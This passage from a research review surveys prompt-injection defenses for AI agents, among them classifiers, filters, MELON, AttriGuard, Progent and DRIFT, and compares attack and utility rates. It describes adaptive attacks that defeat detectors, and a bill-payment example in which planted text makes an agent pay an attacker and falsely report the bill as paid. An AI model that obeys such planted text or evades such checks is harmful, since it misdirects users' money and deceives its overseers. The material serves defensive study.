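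The two positions are compatible. OpenAI's statement is about whether anyone can rule out every injection, while Cherny was describing the attacks that Anthropic and its testers had tried. Cherny's near-zero figure also depends on layers outside the model, so he was not claiming that the model's training alone is sufficient.

Dziemian and co-authors, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, argue that training models to be robust is not enough. They recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. Their recommendation is somewhat more credible because these companies would benefit commercially if customers could rely on the model alone.

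### A low rate and thousands of pages

Dziemian and colleagues warn that even a low success rate matters when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. How much it matters depends on how many of those inputs contain injections and how good the injections are. The expected number of hijackings is

pages read × share of pages with an injection × chance that an injection works

Suppose an agent reads 5,000 pages a day and one page in 1,000 contains an injection, so it meets five injections a day. These figures are invented, and the true share of hostile pages could be much lower. If 0.5% of injections succeed, as in the contest on Opus 4.5, attackers would hijack the agent about once every 40 days. A company running 1,000 such agents would have about 25 hijackings a day.

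But the 0.5% average can understate the risk from an attacker who tests injections before planting them. It could mean that one text in a hundred works half the time and the other 99 never work. The average includes contestants' failed attempts, whereas a real attacker can discard the failures and plant only the text that worked. If the same agent encountered five injections a day that each worked half the time, it would be hijacked two or three times a day.

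The 50% figure is probably too high for ordinary web pages. Contestants wrote for a conversation they could see, while someone who plants text on a public page has to guess what the agent will be doing when it reads the page. An attacker who emails false bills to a company's payment assistant can guess this much better, because the assistant does nearly the same thing every day. The 63 similar texts that worked in half the contest's scenarios also suggest that an attacker doesn't always need to know the task in detail.

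Robust training makes attackers put more effort into preparing an attack. Contestants needed about 200 attempts for each success on Opus 4.5 and about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models are probably harder still. That may be enough protection for an agent that only summarizes public news, where a successful attack earns little. For an agent that can pay bills, a few hundred attempts are little effort for the attacker, who can reuse the result on every customer whose agent runs on the same model.

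The developer can train the next version to resist an attack only after someone notices it. If an injected prompt makes an agent pay the wrong account and report that it has paid the bill, neither the user nor the developer has any reason to investigate, so the same prompt may keep working until the real supplier asks for payment.

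## Detectors and filters

Even well-trained models sometimes follow planted instructions, so many developers add a separate check to the agent. Most of these checks examine each tool result before the agent reads it. If a check finds a suspected injection, the software can drop the result, delete the suspicious part or stop the run. These checks can be used with any model, including closed commercial ones that a company can't retrain.

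### Three kinds of check

Most detectors are classifiers. Developers fine-tune a small language model on harmless text and known injections so it can score how likely a passage is to be an injection. The detector flags any passage that scores above a chosen threshold. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard all work this way. Each has fewer than 300 million parameters and adds almost no delay. Google's Model Armor does the same job, but its design is proprietary.

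A filter such as DataFilter uses a language model to remove the suspected injection and keep the rest. In the bill example, the agent can lose access to the whole file if a classifier detects the added transfer, while a filter can delete the transfer instruction and leave the genuine account and amount.

DataSentinel and MELON test how the text affects a model, regardless of what the text looks like. DataSentinel puts the content being checked after a hidden instruction that tells a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the content has probably diverted it, and the software flags the content.

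MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, to summarize the tool results from the first run. Summarizing requires no payment, so if the same payment appears in both runs, planted text probably caused it. This could catch the added transfer, but it would probably miss the changed payee, because the agent makes that payment only when the user has asked for one, and the second run contains no such request.

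### What the re-tests found

Nasr and colleagues attacked all of these defenses except DataFilter. Against the classifiers, their search attack received the detector's score after every attempt. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) re-tested PIGuard and MELON for comparison with their own defense, allowing 200 attempts per case. Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo's less resource-intensive attack. In cells with a slash, the static rate comes before the adaptive rate.

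| Defense | Nasr and colleagues, adaptive only | Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Over 90% | 7.2% / 15.4% | – |
| PromptGuard | Over 90% | – | – |
| Model Armor | Over 90% | – | – |
| PIGuard | 71% | 0.0% / 28.0% | 4.9% / 52.5% |
| DataFilter | – | 12.6% / 33.4% | – |
| MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of its design | – | 0.0% / 82.0% |

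Contestants in the public competition also produced 123 successful injections against detectors in the strictest setting.

AutoDojo's rates are lower partly because its attacker is much more limited, but they also reflect some real protection. With no defense, AutoDojo hijacked the same GPT-4o-mini agent in 52.4% of cases, so Protect AI's detector prevented about 70% of those hijackings and PIGuard nearly half. Results also depend heavily on the choice of attack. Against DataFilter, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded only 5.7% of the time, about a sixth of AutoDojo's rate.

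The results don't rank the classifiers. PIGuard held up better than Protect AI's detector against Nasr and colleagues and worse against AutoDojo.

Nasr and colleagues tested DataSentinel on text tasks without tools. The model had to judge either a text's sentiment or whether it was spam, and the attacker had to make it do the other task instead. DataSentinel failed in every case, and attacked models did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. On agents, DataSentinel did little even against static attacks. In tests by He and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average attack success rate was 14.0% with DataSentinel and 16.9% without it.

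DataSentinel and MELON both rely on the attacker not knowing the hidden request. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing it, and attackers may be able to find it easily. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, describes testing defenses with coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants read a defense's code, found its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks based on them. They raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% across DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT, a defense that mainly restricts tool calls. The typical increase may be smaller, but the result suggests that anyone with a coding assistant subscription can attempt an informed attack on a defense whose code is public.

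### Tasks lost to false alarms

Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and Protect AI's detector cut clean utility by a quarter to a half on every model they tested, because the detectors also removed harmless content the agent needed. A study by He and colleagues found similar losses. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, clean utility fell from 57.6% to 32.6% with Protect AI's detector and to 34.8% with PIGuard.

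PIGuard made the agent less useful even during attacks. It cut the success rate of static attacks from 16.9% with no defense to 0.9%, but the share of users' tasks the agent completed also fell, from 42.7% to 13.2%. That is an improvement only if the hijackings it prevents would do more harm than the additional tasks left unfinished.

Filters that remove only the suspected injection can avoid much of this loss. PromptArmor, a research filter unrelated to the security company of the same name, prompts an ordinary language model to delete injected instructions. With it, the agent completed 51.6% of tasks under attack, and static attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time. But adaptive attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on Gemini and 41.0% on Llama 3.3 70B.

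The false alarms often come from text that looks nothing like an attack. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks with no injections present and ran fifteen detectors on the results. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gave the maximum score of 1.00 to the password tool's short message confirming the update.

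Protect AI's current detector flagged 30.1% of these harmless results and PIGuard flagged 29.5%. An agent usually needs several results to finish a task, so the errors add up. AgentDojo's tasks take about 3.5 tool calls on average. If each result independently had a 30% chance of a false alarm, the share of tasks with at least one would be

1 − 0.7^3.5 ≈ 71%

Liu measured 69.1% for Protect AI's detector and 59.8% for PIGuard. Liu counts every such task as blocked, which slightly overstates the number blocked, since an agent can sometimes finish without seeing a confirmation message.

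Other detectors were far less disruptive. The larger version of Meta's PromptGuard 2 would have blocked 2.1% of tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the test by He and colleagues, in which PromptGuard lowered clean utility from 57.6% to 40.2%. They may have used an older version, since Liu found that PromptGuard 1 would have blocked 53.6% of tasks.

### When attacks are rare

Every classifier has a threshold, and lowering it catches more injections but also flags more harmless text. The right threshold depends on how common injections are, and they are probably rare in most settings.

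Liu tested injection detectors on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about 74% of injections but also flagged 20% of harmless tool results. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of injections. The best detector in the study, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% at that 1% setting.

| Detector and setting | Injections caught | Injections missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
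|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, default threshold | 74 | 26 | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| PIGuard, 1% false alarms | 2 | 98 | 999 | 0.2% |
| Horizon-Labs, 1% false alarms | 82 | 18 | 999 | 8% |

The last column gives the share of alarms that are injections. Even with the best detector, a person reviewing the alarms would find about 12 harmless results for every injection. This is because there are 999 harmless results for every injected one, so even a 1% error rate on the harmless results produces more alarms than all the injections together.

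If one result in ten contained an injection, the same detector would catch 8,220 injections and raise 900 false alarms, so 90% of its alarms would be real. Many published tests use a similar mix or an even split between injections and clean inputs, which makes detectors look much more precise than they would be in use. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated the same effect for a detector they had trained. They found that 89.3% of its alarms were real when one input in ten was an attack, but only 7.0% were real when one in 1,000 was.

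The problem also affects detectors that monitor an agent's whole run for signs of hijacking. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one such detector ranked attacked runs above harmless ones 88% of the time, but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacked.

Horizon-Labs' detector flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results at its default threshold, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 1%. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service, the detector flagged 0.7% of harmless results. Confirming a rate below one in 1,000 would require testing on many thousands of harmless results.

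### What the classifiers learn

A detector's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on another. PIGuard ranked first among Liu's fifteen detectors on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code, but thirteenth on AgentDojo. On BIPIA, it caught 95.1% of injections at the 1% setting.

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could check it for overlap with the tests. It contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The attacks in Liu's BIPIA test weren't among them, but they came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of document. The data also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, though only as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Training on an attack's wording evidently didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding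 text was unfamiliar.

Horizon-Labs' detector did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks and the parts of its training data that could be checked. Its developers had trained it on injections planted in documents and tool results, the kind of text that agents read. That is a good reason to choose such a detector, but Liu used only static attacks and describes all the detection rates as upper bounds. None of these studies tested the detector against adaptive attacks.

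Shire and Kim found a similar limit when they tried to reduce false alarms. Their best detector flagged 31.4% of harmless prompts that mention security topics, taken from public collections. They retrained it on 419 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. False alarms on other prompts of that kind fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts fell only to 31.0%. The detector would still block many messages at a company whose employees often discuss security.

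Training data also matters for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe wrongly flagged a median of 80% of clean inputs matched to attacked ones. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data lowered this to 17% in applications the probe had already seen.

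Developers can improve a detector somewhat without retraining it. When Liu stripped the field labels from tool results, so that PIGuard received only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and it caught about as many injections as before. At the 1% setting, though, it still caught only 3.0% of injections.

### Large models as detectors

A developer can also prompt a large language model to detect injections. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' email-assistant contest, a model used this way caught 99.4% of attacks, while text classifiers caught 60% to 68%. Contestants needed five to six times as many attempts to get past the model.

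Liu's results for this approach are weaker. Liu gave two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the user's request and one tool result, and prompted them to classify whether the result was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At the 1% setting, they detected between 54% and 78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best small classifiers. Liu tested only one prompt, and the models were small by current standards.

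*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark with more than 32,000 pages built from injections found on real websites, reports that some models recognize an injection when asked to look for one but still follow it while carrying out a task. A separate call to the same model to check for injections can therefore add protection. However, the large model doing the checking also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to mislead it too.

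### Several detectors at once

Developers often combine detectors, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 30% of injections and each flag 1% of harmless results. If their errors are independent, 9% of injections get past both, and the pair flags about 2% of harmless results. But if both were trained on similar data, they may miss mostly the same injections, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 30%. An adaptive attacker will also look for texts that both miss.

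False alarms also add up across detectors. If 34 independent detectors each flagged 0.5% of harmless results, and the software stopped every result that any detector flagged, it would stop about 16% of the harmless results.

Abdelnabi and colleagues included a setting in which an email had to get past all four defenses in their contest at once: spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shield classifier, a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker, which checks a model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from its task. Combining the defenses significantly reduced the attackers' success, partly because evading detection partly conflicts with controlling the agent. Detected attacks made the assistant send the attacker's email far more often than undetected ones did. Ma and colleagues saw the same conflict when their attacking model focused on getting past a filter.

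Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, write that stacking detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, and that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined. They don't give a success rate for the combinations. Both findings can be true, since a stack can make successful attacks much rarer without stopping all of them.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a stack of 34 detectors against one set of 20 adaptive attacks aimed at a single detector in the stack. That detector missed all 20, but the stack as a whole caught them. Other detectors can therefore catch attacks that one misses, though this test did not include an attacker trying to beat the whole stack. In a separate test on long business documents, the stack caught only 22 of 30 paraphrased injections.

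False alarms should also be monitored closely in larger stacks of defenses. The layered defense in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) flagged 5.7% of legitimate documents, a rate its developers consider acceptable. If the errors were independent, an agent that reads ten documents for a task would get at least one false alarm about 44% of the time.

### SIEVE and AttriGuard

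Some newer defenses check the agent's proposed actions, and their developers have run their own adaptive tests. In *SIEVE*, Liang, Hu and colleagues start from a bill much like the one in the running example, with a genuine account and a planted demand for an extra fee. Before the agent reads anything, SIEVE uses a language model to turn the user's request into a plan that lists the expected tool calls and where each argument should come from. If a proposed call matches the plan exactly, ordinary code lets it through. Otherwise, it goes to a second check.

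A payment based on a plain-text bill always needs SIEVE's second check, because code can't identify which part of the text is the right account. In that check, a language model rates how necessary the tool call is for the user's task. This rating makes up 70% of a score between 0 and 1, and the other 30% comes from the call's relevance, its source and the risk of the tool. SIEVE blocks calls that score 0.5 or less, approves those that score at least 0.8, and prompts the user about the rest.

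AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, keeps the user's request, which MELON removes, and weakens the outside text instead. Before each tool call, a language model rewrites all the outside text the agent has read, turning commands into neutral third-person statements while trying to preserve the facts. The agent then repeats its current step with the rewritten text. If it proposes the same call, the call goes ahead. If it chooses the same tool with different arguments, another model decides whether the original call fits the user's request.

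| | SIEVE | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked cases | 320 | 61 |
| Adaptive attempts per case | One rewrite | Up to 200, or 500 in a further test on Gemini |
| What the attacker knew | The scoring rules and how SIEVE had handled the original attack | How the defense works and what it decided after each attempt |
| Static success rate | 5.94% | 0% |
| Adaptive success rate | 7.5% | 6.56% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.84% on Llama 3.3 70B |

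SIEVE's increase was five successful attacks, from 19 to 24. The attacker was well informed but couldn't learn from failed attempts, so the test shows only that knowing the rules isn't enough to write a working attack on the first try. Other defenses might also have passed such a test. When He and colleagues attacked MELON on Gemini, the median successful search took 10.5 attempts, so a single attempt would have missed most of the successes.

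AttriGuard's test is much stronger evidence. On Gemini, 500 attempts per case produced no more successful attacks against AttriGuard than 200 did, while the attack success rate against MELON rose from 82.0% to 90.2%. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard had the same fairly mild goal of making the agent visit a certain website. But its 6.56% attack success rate represents only four of 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

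The attacker may also have been weaker than the one in *The Attacker Moves Second*, even though He and colleagues adapted their method from it. In the same test, they broke Meta SecAlign in 24.6% of cases, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap, since half of Nasr and colleagues' successful searches on that model needed 37 queries or fewer. The two teams used different AgentDojo cases, which may explain some of the gap. AttriGuard's lead over PIGuard and MELON is therefore more reliable than its exact success rate, because all three faced the same attacker.

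Both defenses preserved most of the agent's usefulness. With SIEVE, the agent completed 97.5% of the tasks in the main benchmark when there was no attack. With AttriGuard, performance without an attack (clean utility) was close to the undefended agent's in most settings, though each task took about three times as long. AttriGuard's adaptive test used a stronger form of rewriting than its main utility tests. In a separate comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, the stronger form lowered clean utility from 70.6% to 67.6%, so the additional loss is probably small.

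Neither defense can tell whether the content it relies on is genuine. In all 19 of SIEVE's original failures, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a calendar event, and the attacker had completely replaced the real instructions. He and colleagues excluded tasks like these from their tests, along with attacks that change only what the agent writes and involve no tool call. These exclusions removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 pairs. The changed payee is a similar case, because the user has asked the agent to take the account from the file. If the planted text states a false account as fact, AttriGuard's rewriting is supposed to preserve it, and the agent may choose the same account again when it repeats the step.

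## Limits on the tools an agent may call

A developer can decide in advance what the agent may do and have ordinary code block everything else, instead of checking each text or action for signs of an attack. An agent with no payment tool can't send money to an attacker, however persuasive the planted text is.

Security engineers call this idea least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Narisetty and colleagues list it among design principles that date from 1975. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to most programs, because an agent's job changes with every request.

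### Fixed limits

The simplest limits stay the same for every task. A developer can give an agent read-only access, so it can open files but not change, send or buy anything. If the agent needs to act, the developer can restrict it to a list of allowed recipients or cap the size of a payment.

Limits on tools work very well when no user task needs the forbidden action. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers questions about hospital records. An attacker had planted false examples in its knowledge base to make it delete the database. Forbidding the delete tool stopped every attack, and the agent could usually answer the question another way. On Agent Security Bench, where attackers add malicious tools to the agent's tools, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time with no defense and never when the agent could call only tools its developer trusted.

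Those zeros depend on the attacker needing a tool that the user doesn't need. In the bill example, both need the payment tool.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, limits an agent to two of three properties within one session: it reads untrusted content, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent should have all three only if a person supervises it or some other reliable check is in place.

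An agent that pays bills from a file strangers can write to has all three properties. For it to run unsupervised under the rule, the developer would have to take bills only from a trusted source, keep the agent away from the user's account, or have it prepare payments without sending them. The rule is useful at the design stage because developers can apply it without predicting what an attack will look like. But it is coarse, since it allows an agent with no private data to read hostile web pages and post in public, and an attacker could still choose what that agent posts.

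### Limits for each task

A developer can get closer to least privilege by limiting the agent's tools separately for each request. AgentDojo includes a simple version called a tool filter. Before the run starts, a language model picks the tools that the request seems to need, and the software removes the rest.

In GPT-4o tests by Shi, He and colleagues, the tool filter cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attack from 41.2% to 8.4%, but clean utility also fell, from 79.4% to 66.0%. In the bank setting, 15.3% of attacks still succeeded. The filter can only keep or remove a whole tool, and a user who wants to pay a bill needs the payment tool.

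Progent also checks the arguments to a tool call. Each rule in its policy allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions, such as a maximum amount or a list of accounts.

A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. The agent hasn't read any outside content yet, so planted text can't affect the draft. The first version of Progent prompted this model to restrict an argument only if the request contained the relevant information. For "pay the bill in this file", the model can limit reading to the named file, but it must leave the account and the amount unrestricted.

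When the agent proposes a tool call, code looks up the rules for that tool and checks those that forbid calls before those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions match the arguments determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule matches, the code blocks the call. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try something else. The developer can choose to end the run or notify the user instead.

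People can also write rules that apply to every task. Code checks these first, and model-written rules cannot override them. If a company forbids payments over a certain amount, the limit holds whatever the agent reads.

#### Updating the policy during a run

An agent sometimes needs permissions that can't be worked out from the user's request. Shi, He and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects employees' hobbies from Slack and finds that one person has only posted a link to a blog. The agent then needs permission to open the blog.

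After each tool call, a model decides whether the result could help improve the policy. It sees the request and the call but not the result. If it answers yes, a model then reads the result and drafts a new policy. Planted text can influence this draft, so code compares it with the old policy before adopting it. Call A(P) the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. The software accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

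A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change narrows the policy if the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. The software checks this with a solver, a program that reasons about all possible arguments to a call at once instead of trying examples. Any other change counts as an expansion and must be approved by the user or allowed by a standing setting.

Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink. This is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the right calls remain. For example, the current policy for the bill might let the agent read the file and pay any account.

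| Proposed new policy | Does it allow anything new? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file; pay only the supplier's account | No | The software accepts it |
| Read the file; pay only the attacker's account | No | The software accepts it |
| Read the file; pay any account; change the user's password | Yes | The change needs approval |

If planted text convinces the model that the attacker's account belongs to the supplier, Progent will accept a policy that permits payments only to the attacker, and will then block payments to the real supplier. Shi, He and colleagues avoid this problem in their banking example by taking the account number from a tool that returns only trusted recipients, but a file that strangers can write to does not guarantee that the recipient is trusted.

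### A policy for the bill

In plain language, a policy for the bill could look like this, with an invented limit of $200:

1. The agent may read the file that the user named.
2. The agent may make one payment of up to $200.
3. The agent may not call any other tool.

If the agent pays the real bill first, the second rule stops the added transfer. But the planted text may tell the agent to pay the attacker first, as AgentDojo's standard attack does. The code would then allow that payment and block the real bill. The policy limits the agent to one payment and the user's loss to $200, but the model still determines who gets the money.

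The changed payee satisfies all three rules. The user could stop it by adding a fourth rule that limits payments to accounts they have paid before.

| Situation | Rules 1 to 3 | With the payee rule |
|---|---|---|
| Added transfer after the real bill | The transfer fails | The transfer fails |
| Added transfer before the real bill | The attacker gets one payment and the bill stays unpaid | The transfer fails |
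| Changed payee | The attacker gets the payment | The payment fails |
| No attack, known supplier | The supplier gets the payment | The supplier gets the payment |
| No attack, new supplier | The supplier gets the payment | The payment fails until the user adds the account |

The payee rule works because the list comes from the user's own records, not from the file. It doesn't help if the attacker is someone the user has paid before, and it hinders payment whenever a bill comes from a new supplier.

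Progent's conditions apply to the arguments of a single call, so they can't limit the number of payments. To allow only one, a developer would need an update that withdraws permission after the first payment. The model probably wouldn't write that update itself, because the prompt in Progent's first version included an instruction not to change the policy after an action that completes the task.

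Progent's automatic updates offer another way to stop the added transfer. After the agent reads the bill, the model can narrow the policy to allow payments only to the account listed there. With GPT-4o, turning on updates lowered attack success in the bank setting from 9.7% to 2.8%, which Shi, He and colleagues attribute to the initial policies being too broad for some requests. For this to work on the bill, the model must pick out the genuine account from a file that also contains the attacker's.

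Shi, He and colleagues don't expect Progent to stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Their example is an attacker who gets an agent to favor one product among several valid options. Changing the payee of a payment is the same kind of attack if the policy doesn't restrict who can be paid.

### DRIFT: a plan, a checklist and a filter

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, combine limits on tool calls with a filter on what the agent reads. DRIFT has three parts.

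Before the run, a language model called the planner reads the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete it. For each call, it also writes a checklist of the arguments and where their values should come from. Suppose a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, and planted text asks for one from London to New York. A list of allowed tools would permit both because they use the same booking tool, but the second flight doesn't match the checklist.

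DRIFT's validator compares each proposed call with the plan and the checklist. If a call isn't in the plan, DRIFT sorts it by the harm it could do. Calls that only read information go ahead. If a call changes data or contacts someone outside, a language model checks whether it fits the user's intention. DRIFT adds the call to the plan if it fits and refers it to the user if it doesn't.

The filter, also a language model, reads every tool result and identifies instructions that conflict with the user's request. Ordinary code then removes those instructions before the result enters the agent's memory, where they could influence later steps. This defense also covers attacks that no limit on tools can stop, such as planted text that makes the agent recommend a certain hotel in its final answer.

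For the bill, the plan would be to read the file and make one payment, using the account and amount listed there. An added transfer doesn't fit this plan, so the validator would review it. A changed payee fits both the plan and the checklist, because the false account is in the file too. The filter might remove the planted text if it reads like an order, but probably not if it looks like ordinary payment details.

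Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent and ran AgentDojo's static attack.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 63.6% |
| Plan and checklist, strictly enforced | 2.1% | 43.2% |
| The same, with review of unplanned calls | 5.4% | 58.5% |
| The same, with the filter | 1.4% | 57.3% |
| Filter only | 9.0% | 61.5% |

A fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also prevented the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Agents with fixed and flexible plans did about equally well on tasks with one or two tool calls, but those with fixed plans completed far fewer tasks with three or more. Letting a model approve departures from the plan recovered most of the loss but also allowed some attacks to succeed.

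### What Progent's developers found

Shi, He and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. With no defense, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time. The first policy alone lowered this to 2.5%, and updating the policy lowered it to 1.0%. In the test with updates, the software approved every expansion of the policy, as a careless user might, so the 1.0% includes no benefit from a person refusing suspicious changes.

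The first version of the paper, which had a slightly higher starting rate of 2.2%, gives detailed results for adaptive attacks on the policy writer. In these attacks, the researchers added text meant to influence the updates.

| Aim of the added text | All settings | Bank | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 2.2% | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Prevent any update | 1.3% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Get the attacker's tools allowed, without naming them | 4.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
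| Get specific tools allowed | 2.5% | 1.4% | 10.0% |

Shi, He and colleagues conclude that the updates are robust, and the overall rates support this for the attacks they tried. But in the bank setting, one added request raised successful attacks from 4 to 18 out of 144. The added text was also written in advance and not revised after failures, so this was a much weaker test than the searches that defeated the prompt-based defenses and detectors. A search could have started from the wording that worked in the bank setting.

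### Why code and models fail differently

Code that checks an account number against a list gives the same result whether the planted text is polite, urgent or disguised as an invoice. Rewording the text helps an attacker only if it changes the proposed call or the rules themselves. A language model that reads the text can respond to these differences, even if its only job is to protect the agent.

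Both Progent and DRIFT use models during the run, and some of those models read outside text.

| Component | What does the work | Exposure to planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Progent's first policy | Model | None |
| Progent's check of each call | Code | Only through the call's arguments |
| Progent's updates | Model | Reads the tool result |
| Progent's comparison of policies | Code | Only through the proposed rules |
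| DRIFT's plan and checklist | Model | None |
| DRIFT's review of unplanned calls | Model | The proposed call may contain the attacker's values |
| DRIFT's filter | Model | Reads the tool result |

Shi, He and colleagues tested how much this exposure matters by changing the model that wrote Progent's policies. The agent was GPT-4o throughout, the attack was static, and the software adopted updates automatically.

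| Policy writer | Attack success, first policy only | Attack success, with updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 19.4% |

(The 19.4% combines the paper's separate results for the four AgentDojo settings.) Llama wrote the safest first policies, but its updates let in nearly ten times as many attacks. The same code enforced the rules in both cases, but Llama had to read the attacker's text to write the updates. Shi, He and colleagues suggest that weaker models used false information from that text or followed instructions in it.

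Progent compares old and new policies to prevent this, and permission for an extra tool would count as an expansion. The comparison helps only if someone is willing to refuse expansions, and for some requests refusing isn't practical. When a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks on a to-do list, the permissions have to come from the list, and in the first version the policy writer's prompt included an instruction to add tools on that basis.

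Code that enforces a policy correctly will still enforce a bad policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on policies being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Progent's tools check for invalid or overlapping rules, but they can't detect when a valid rule allows too much. Narisetty and colleagues cite an old requirement that a security check be small enough for people to verify. Progent's checking code may meet it, but a policy is harder to verify when a model writes a new one for each request.

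Li and colleagues also ran adaptive tests on DRIFT, aimed only at its filter. Hand-written text claiming there was nothing for the filter to remove raised the attack success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and attacks found by automated search raised it to 2.0%. They developed the searched attacks on several cases that DRIFT had blocked. They regarded the filter as the only part an attacker could target, but a hijacked agent also chooses the calls that the validator reviews, so an attacker might be able to make a harmful call look like a reasonable step in the task.

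### Outside tests

AutoDojo, whose attacker sees only how often each injection works, tested both defenses on five models. The static rate comes before the adaptive one.

| Model | No defense | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 8.2% / 7.7% | 2.6% / 6.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 1.5% / 3.6% | 3.9% / 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 2.8% / 4.6% | 1.3% / 2.8% |
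| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 1.8% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.3% / 1.5% |

Adapting the attack more than doubled its success rate against DRIFT on every model, though from a low starting point. Ma and colleagues attribute the increase to the models DRIFT uses during the run, and say that its filter in effect adds a detector to the system. The attack success rate against Progent rose on three models and fell slightly on the other two. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, the static attack succeeded in 32 of 389 cases and the adaptive one in 30.

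Both defenses did much better than most of the detectors in the same benchmark, and Progent's result under static attacks predicted its result under adaptive attacks fairly well.

These rates could still be too low, because Progent and DRIFT are the two defenses for which AutoDojo developed its injections on a cheaper substitute model. One of the older adaptive attacks also did better than AutoDojo against DRIFT with the same number of runs.

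In AutoDojo's tests, 8.2% of static attacks succeeded against Progent, well above the 1.0% that Progent's developers reported. Part of the gap arises because AutoDojo omits the tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, where Progent did best. Leaving the workspace out of the first version's results raises Progent's overall rate from 2.2% to 3.3%. The agent's model probably explains much of the rest. When Li and colleagues ran Progent on GPT-4o-mini with the workspace included, 9.4% of static attacks succeeded.

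Narisetty and colleagues ran a small test of Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that Progent's developers hadn't tried. Averaged over three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time with no defense and 4.2% with Progent. A hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the ordinary attack, which suggests that it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try an optimized attack, and they describe the result as one data point on a weak model.

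The evidence for Progent is therefore better than the evidence for most defenses that only change the prompt or look for injections. But Nasr and colleagues, who allowed their search attack up to 800 queries per scenario, didn't test Progent. A stronger search would be most useful against Progent's policy updates. With updates off and a correct policy, it could only find harmful calls that the policy already allows.

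### The cost in tasks and time

The limits also stop agents from doing some of what users want. These are AutoDojo's results for clean utility.

| Model | No defense | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 50.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 45.6% |

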